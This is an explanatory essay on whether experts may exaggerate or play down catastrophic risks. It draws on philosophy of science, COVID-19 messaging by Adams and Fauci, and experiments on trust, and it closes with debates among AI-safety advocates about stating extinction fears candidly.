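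The evidence for separation is indirect. At the Federal Reserve, publication mainly encouraged newer members to prepare more for the discussion of the economy, while the signs of conformity appeared in the discussion of policy. This suggests that people speak more freely about facts than about what to do. But the same members took part in both discussions. Greenspan, the chairman, also spoke little in the first and opened the second with his own proposal, so the difference may come from members speaking after him.

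Hansen and colleagues recommend a different kind of separation, based on the Bank of England's two-day meetings. Members debate the economy freely on the first day and read prepared explanations of their policy positions on the second. In 2015, the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. This protects members while they are still changing their minds and makes them answerable for their conclusions. A flood panel could similarly argue in private and then publish each member's final probability with reasons.

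In 1983, a committee of the US National Research Council advised regulators to distinguish clearly between assessing risks and deciding how to manage them, but it did not recommend giving the two jobs to separate organisations. Whoever passes estimates from the assessors to the decision-makers can also distort them, as the official who spoke for the earthquake experts at L'Aquila did. The assessors should therefore publish their own figures before anyone announces a recommendation.

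## Is it ever right to exaggerate or play down a catastrophic risk?

Good rules make misreporting harder, but a flood adviser with a credence of 3% can still report 6%. They may even think it would be wrong to report 3%, because people downstream could drown if the council leaves them out of its calculations. Whether the adviser is right to exaggerate depends partly on what they do, since people use "exaggerating" to mean several different things.

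An adviser who believes the yearly flood risk is 3% but reports 6% is stating a false probability. The adviser could instead say only true things and choose which to emphasise. For example, a 3% risk each year amounts to a 60% chance of at least one flood in 30 years (1 − 0.97³⁰, if the years are independent), which sounds far more alarming. The adviser also has to choose how much evidence to require before saying flatly that the river bank is unsafe. An adviser who says this on fairly weak evidence, but requires strong evidence to call the bank safe, is being cautious about floods without misstating any probability.

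### How sure should an expert be before saying so?

Philosophers have debated how much evidence scientists need before accepting a hypothesis since at least the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

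Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments by reporting the probability and letting other people decide what to do. In his view, a scientist who says the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, which itself requires a value judgment.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended reporting the probability of a hypothesis. In his example, a batch of polio vaccine might be given to children by a doctor or to pet monkeys by a vet. Suppose a scientist is 99% sure that the batch contains no live virus, the doctor needs to be 99.99% sure and the vet needs to be 95% sure. Calling the batch safe would mislead the doctor, and calling it unsafe would mislead the vet, but both can decide well if the scientist reports 99%. Rudner had objected that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about that probability. Jeffrey replied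 that scientists need not accept hypotheses of this kind either, though he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view.

Jeffrey seems right that having a credence is different from accepting a claim about it. I can be 3% confident of a flood without first concluding that 3% is the correct figure. But experts build their probabilities from data, and it is harder to keep value judgments out of the data. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* discusses a 1978 study of liver cancer in rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Over the next 14 years, three groups re-examined the study's slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Suppose 10 of 50 rats clearly have tumours and another 10 are borderline. The rate is then 20% or 40%, depending on how researchers classify the borderline slides. Counting too few tumours could lead to weak regulation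 and counting too many to needless regulation, so somebody has to judge which mistake would be worse.

Douglas argues that experts may use values to help decide how much evidence a claim needs, but not as a substitute for evidence. The flood adviser could therefore count doubtful old records as floods, preferably while saying so, but could not turn 3% into 6%. The council already allowed for flood damage when it set its threshold at 5%. An adviser who doubles the probability because floods are terrible makes the council count that damage twice, which has the same effect as secretly raising the loss from 20 to 40.

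### The case for shading

The best argument for stating a false figure is that the audience may underreact to an honest one. Suppose the council halves every probability it hears. If an expert whose credence is 3% reports it honestly, the council will believe 1.5%, so the expert would have to report 6% for the council to believe 3%. Even a small effect matters when the stakes are very high. If a disaster would kill a million people, a lie that lowers its probability by a tenth of a percentage point saves 1,000 lives on average, and most people accept lies that do much less good.

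Exaggeration might also help countries to cooperate. Hong and Zhao (2014), in *Information manipulation and climate agreements*, modelled countries deciding whether to join a climate treaty. Countries are tempted to stay out and benefit from everybody else's efforts. Judged after the fact, exaggerating the damage from climate change can lead more countries in the model to join, which eventually raises global welfare. But the effect on both participation and welfare is ambiguous when judged in advance.

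For example, suppose mild and severe damage are equally likely, and that honest reports would lead 20 countries to join an agreement if the damage is mild and 100 if it is severe, an average of 60. If campaigners always say "severe", and countries know this, they learn nothing from the reports and the same number join in both cases. Exaggeration therefore raises average participation if that number is 70 and lowers it if it is 40. Either way, the agreement gains members when the damage is mild and loses them when it is severe. Hong and Zhao objected in *Media bias and the climate issue* that the press had reported only one side of their result.

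Experts who would never state a false probability still have to choose what to emphasise. In a 1989 magazine interview, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a "double ethical bind". As scientists, he and his colleagues had to include all their doubts, but as human beings who wanted to prevent a disaster, they needed media coverage. He said they therefore had to "offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and make little mention of their doubts. He said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

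Critics often quoted this without the last part. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon even attributed to Schneider a sentence about "stretching the truth" that Schneider had never said. Schneider replied that he had been criticizing the media's demand for soundbites, not recommending exaggeration. He suggested using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and backing up short statements with articles and books that give the caveats. He also wanted scientists to tell audiences that the odds are a scientific question but what to do about them is a value choice. His original words do sound partly like advice about what to leave out, but he did not suggest giving false odds.

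Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. As Moore (2018) explains in a reply, John treats people who trust science as judging that they should accept any claim that meets scientists' standards of evidence and, roughly, that scientific institutions can be relied on to put forward such claims. If so, an individual scientist's beliefs matter little. A scientist with private doubts about a well-established result can report it without failing the people who trust science. Openness can do harm, because people with an idealised picture of science may reject sound results once they see how scientists really work.

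This supports the flood adviser less than it might seem to, because John would replace the duty of sincerity with a ban on "wishful speaking", roughly, asserting something because it would be useful for people to believe it. Saying 6% to get the defences built is a clear example. Moore finds John's argument persuasive at first glance but disquieting, and compares it to the way doctors treated patients in the 1950s. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, reads John as allowing experts to lie to sustain public trust, and rejects that view.

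### The case against

An adviser who falsely reports 6% takes a decision that belongs to the council. Given an honest report, the council might have openly refused to pay to protect people downstream, and voters could have judged it for refusing. After the false report, neither the council nor the voters know there was a choice to debate.

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed that anyone thinking of lying should first look for a truthful alternative, and then ask whether they could defend the lie to a public of reasonable people, including those it would deceive. She accepted that a democracy may adopt some deceptive practices, such as unmarked police cars, if it debates them in advance. The flood adviser would probably fail Bok's test, because they could instead argue truthfully that the council should count the loss as 40.

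Lying about a risk might sometimes be acceptable. Suppose an engineer thinks a dam has a 30% chance of bursting tonight, and knows that the villagers below will leave only if they hear that it is certain to burst. If asked the day before, most of the villagers would probably have wanted the engineer to say whatever would get them out. Lying is harder to justify for experts on long-term catastrophes, because they usually have months or years to make an honest case and will need people to believe them again.

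Exaggeration also harms honest advisers. Suppose half of all advisers double their figures, the council can't tell which ones, and credences of 3% and 6% are equally common. A report of 6% is then equally likely to come from an exaggerator who believes 3% or an honest adviser who believes 6%. The council will put the risk at 4.5% and do nothing, even when the honest adviser is right and the town should build. An adviser who considers only how their own lie affects today's decision will miss this harm.

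### If everyone expects exaggeration

Inflated numbers deceive nobody when the audience expects the exaggeration and fully corrects for it, as in Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium. If everybody knows that advisers double their figures, honesty seems to require an adviser who believes the risk is 3% to say "6%", because saying "3%" would mislead the audience into believing 1.5%.

Exaggerating to offset listeners' discounting works only if everyone knows the convention. Suppose an adviser puts a risk at 3%, and half the councillors halve what they hear while the other half take it literally. A report of 3% leaves the first group believing 1.5%, and a report of 6% leaves the second believing 6%, so no single report conveys 3% to both groups. Audiences may also correct too little, as Cai and Wang's students did. An adviser who benefits from this undercorrection is still deceiving people, even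 if everyone expects some exaggeration.

The same difficulty weakens the argument for exaggerating to an audience that underreacts. The adviser can't correct for the council halving the estimate without knowing that the council discounts it, and by how much. It would be safer to say "3%, and I haven't rounded it up", and then explain what this means over 30 years.

### Masks and herd immunity

People who defend exaggerating a risk for a good cause should ask whether they would also defend playing one down for the same reason. The official who told L'Aquila's residents to relax before the 2009 earthquake presumably thought staying calm would be good for them.

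The COVID-19 pandemic produced two disputed cases. On 29 February 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told the public to stop buying masks. He said masks were not effective in protecting the public, but that health workers needed them. In March, Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease expert, said there was no reason for people to walk around in masks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended cloth face coverings on 3 April, after evidence grew that people without symptoms could spread the virus. In June, Fauci said concern about shortages had been a reason for the earlier advice.

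The evidence is mixed on whether officials lied to save masks for hospitals, as many people concluded. In a private email on 5 February that journalists obtained the next year, Fauci wrote that the typical drugstore mask was not really effective at keeping out the virus. If he believed this, his public advice in March was not a false report. He may have misjudged the evidence or required too much of it before recommending a cheap precaution. The advice was still misleading in its emphasis. Officials could have said that masks might help a little but that nurses needed them more. This would have passed Bok's test because it openly asks people to make a sacrifice.

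Fauci's estimates of the herd-immunity threshold are a clearer case. The threshold is the share of people who must be immune before an epidemic starts to shrink. In the simplest model, it is 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. In early 2020, Fauci and most other experts put the threshold at 60–70%. Late that year, he began saying 70–75%, and then 80–85%.

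Fauci told *The New York Times* that December that new science was only part of the reason. He had said 70–75% when polls suggested only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When newer polls suggested 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit." He believed the true figure was between 70% and 90%, but would not say 90% because it might discourage people.

In Fauci's defence, the threshold was very uncertain. A range of 70–90% corresponds to values of R from about 3.3 to 10, and his later figures all fell within it. Choosing one end of an honest range is closer to selective emphasis than to inventing a number. But listeners heard an estimate of the threshold and had no way of knowing that it also depended on the polls. Jeffrey's point about the vaccine applies here too. A figure chosen to encourage vaccination could mislead an official planning how many doses to order. In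 a country of about 330 million, the difference between 70% and 85% is about 50 million people.

### What happens when people find out

Experiments suggest that deception damages trust for longer than other bad behaviour. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow reported in 2006 that participants in a repeated money game could regain trust in a partner who had behaved selfishly, once that partner had acted fairly for several rounds. If the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology. The partners were strangers with no reputation, so the result may not apply to a well-known expert.

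In 2020, Kreps and Kriner ran five survey experiments on more than 6,000 Americans. They found that playing down the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections could raise support for policies in the short term. But when the projections later changed, this effect could shrink and trust in science could fall.

In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, Petersen and colleagues found in 2021 that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust. A philosopher argues in Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less* that some kinds of openness reduce trust. Both can be true, because being open about a vaccine's risks is different from being open about scientists' failings.

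Exaggerated warnings also produce more false alarms. Simmons and Sutter estimated in 2009 that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people in American areas where the share of tornado warnings that were false was one standard deviation higher. Forecasters had issued those warnings honestly, so people might react more strongly to false alarms if they suspected exaggeration.

The loss of trust can be uneven. After hackers released climate scientists' emails in 2009, critics accused the scientists of manipulating evidence, though several inquiries cleared them of fraud. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that mainly conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views lost trust. Chicago Booth describes Huppert and Levine's theory about when people value dishonesty in a leader. If supporters forgive a lie that serves their side, an adviser caught exaggerating may mainly lose the trust of the people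 they most needed to persuade.

### How much should people say about AI risk?

People worried about AI disagree about whether to state their full concern. In their 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and a co-author credited only as Gabe accused many people in AI safety of hiding theirs. They claimed that these people privately thought progress towards human-level AI should stop, and that otherwise there was a more than 10% chance of everyone dying, but publicly promoted "responsible scaling policies". Under these policies, companies promise safeguards as their models become more capable. Leahy and Gabe argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, and that people should be honest even if they expect honesty to make disaster more likely.

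They had often heard that they were a minority and that most people in AI safety disagreed with them about stopping. Their most persuasive argument is that concealing a worry can make other advisers' honest warnings less credible, just as exaggeration does. If ten experts have the same worry and nine keep quiet about it, the tenth looks like a crank.

One reader objected that hiding a belief is misleading but not what most people mean by a lie, and that somebody who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more achievable. The researcher Paul Christiano, whom the essay singled out, replied that he had never hidden his views. Others said that Leahy and Gabe had little evidence of bad faith, and that many of the people they criticized thought well-designed regulation could bring the risk below 10% without a complete stop. In *On lies and liars*, Leahy's co-author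 defended a definition of lying that includes anything that predictably makes people more wrong, even by accident. That definition is too broad to be much use here because it doesn't distinguish a dishonest expert from a misunderstood one.

Most of this dispute is about emphasis. In a reply to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, one commenter described policy advisers who warn that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, although they worry more about AI taking over. The commenter didn't consider this lying, because the advisers believed in both dangers, but would consider it lying if they understated the takeover risk when asked directly.

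Even when an expert is asked directly about a risk, it may be unclear what counts as an honest answer. A US senator once asked Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, what risk human-like AI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny answered, "I don't know", called the question really difficult, and discussed precautions that would be useful whether such AI was near or far off. Some commenters thought this was evasive, given what they assumed Matheny believed. Others pointed out that the question was partly about timing, and that "I don't know" could well have been a truthful answer to that part.

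Candour may also be more effective than its critics expect. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a dinner where other guests cautiously told an elected official that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares argues that people who ask for mild rules while privately fearing extinction seem "fishy", because the rules don't match the danger.

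Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares thinks politicians saw the bill as an attempt to protect big companies because its supporters hadn't said clearly enough that they feared extinction. A friend of his who helped write the bill thought it might have passed if it had been milder. Soares concedes that the evidence fits both views.

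He offers the response to his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as better evidence. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five praised it strongly. This suggests that blunt warnings need not end a conversation, but the sample is small and selective. Most elected officials declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised the book privately would not endorse it publicly. The friend added that candour might not have worked in 2023 even though it did in 2025.

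People who replied to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* agreed that people should state their concerns plainly, but warned against treating disputed claims as obvious. Soares answered that he wanted people to name the problem they thought was real, not to pretend to be certain. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant who had once made complaints like Leahy's said that, after moving to Washington, they had become more sympathetic to people who work with government.

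A policy adviser could support a modest bill and still say, "I think the danger is greater than this bill assumes, and I would prefer stronger rules." This would mislead no one about the adviser's views and would make it easier for others to speak. The adviser might lose some influence, but neither side has more than anecdotes about how much.
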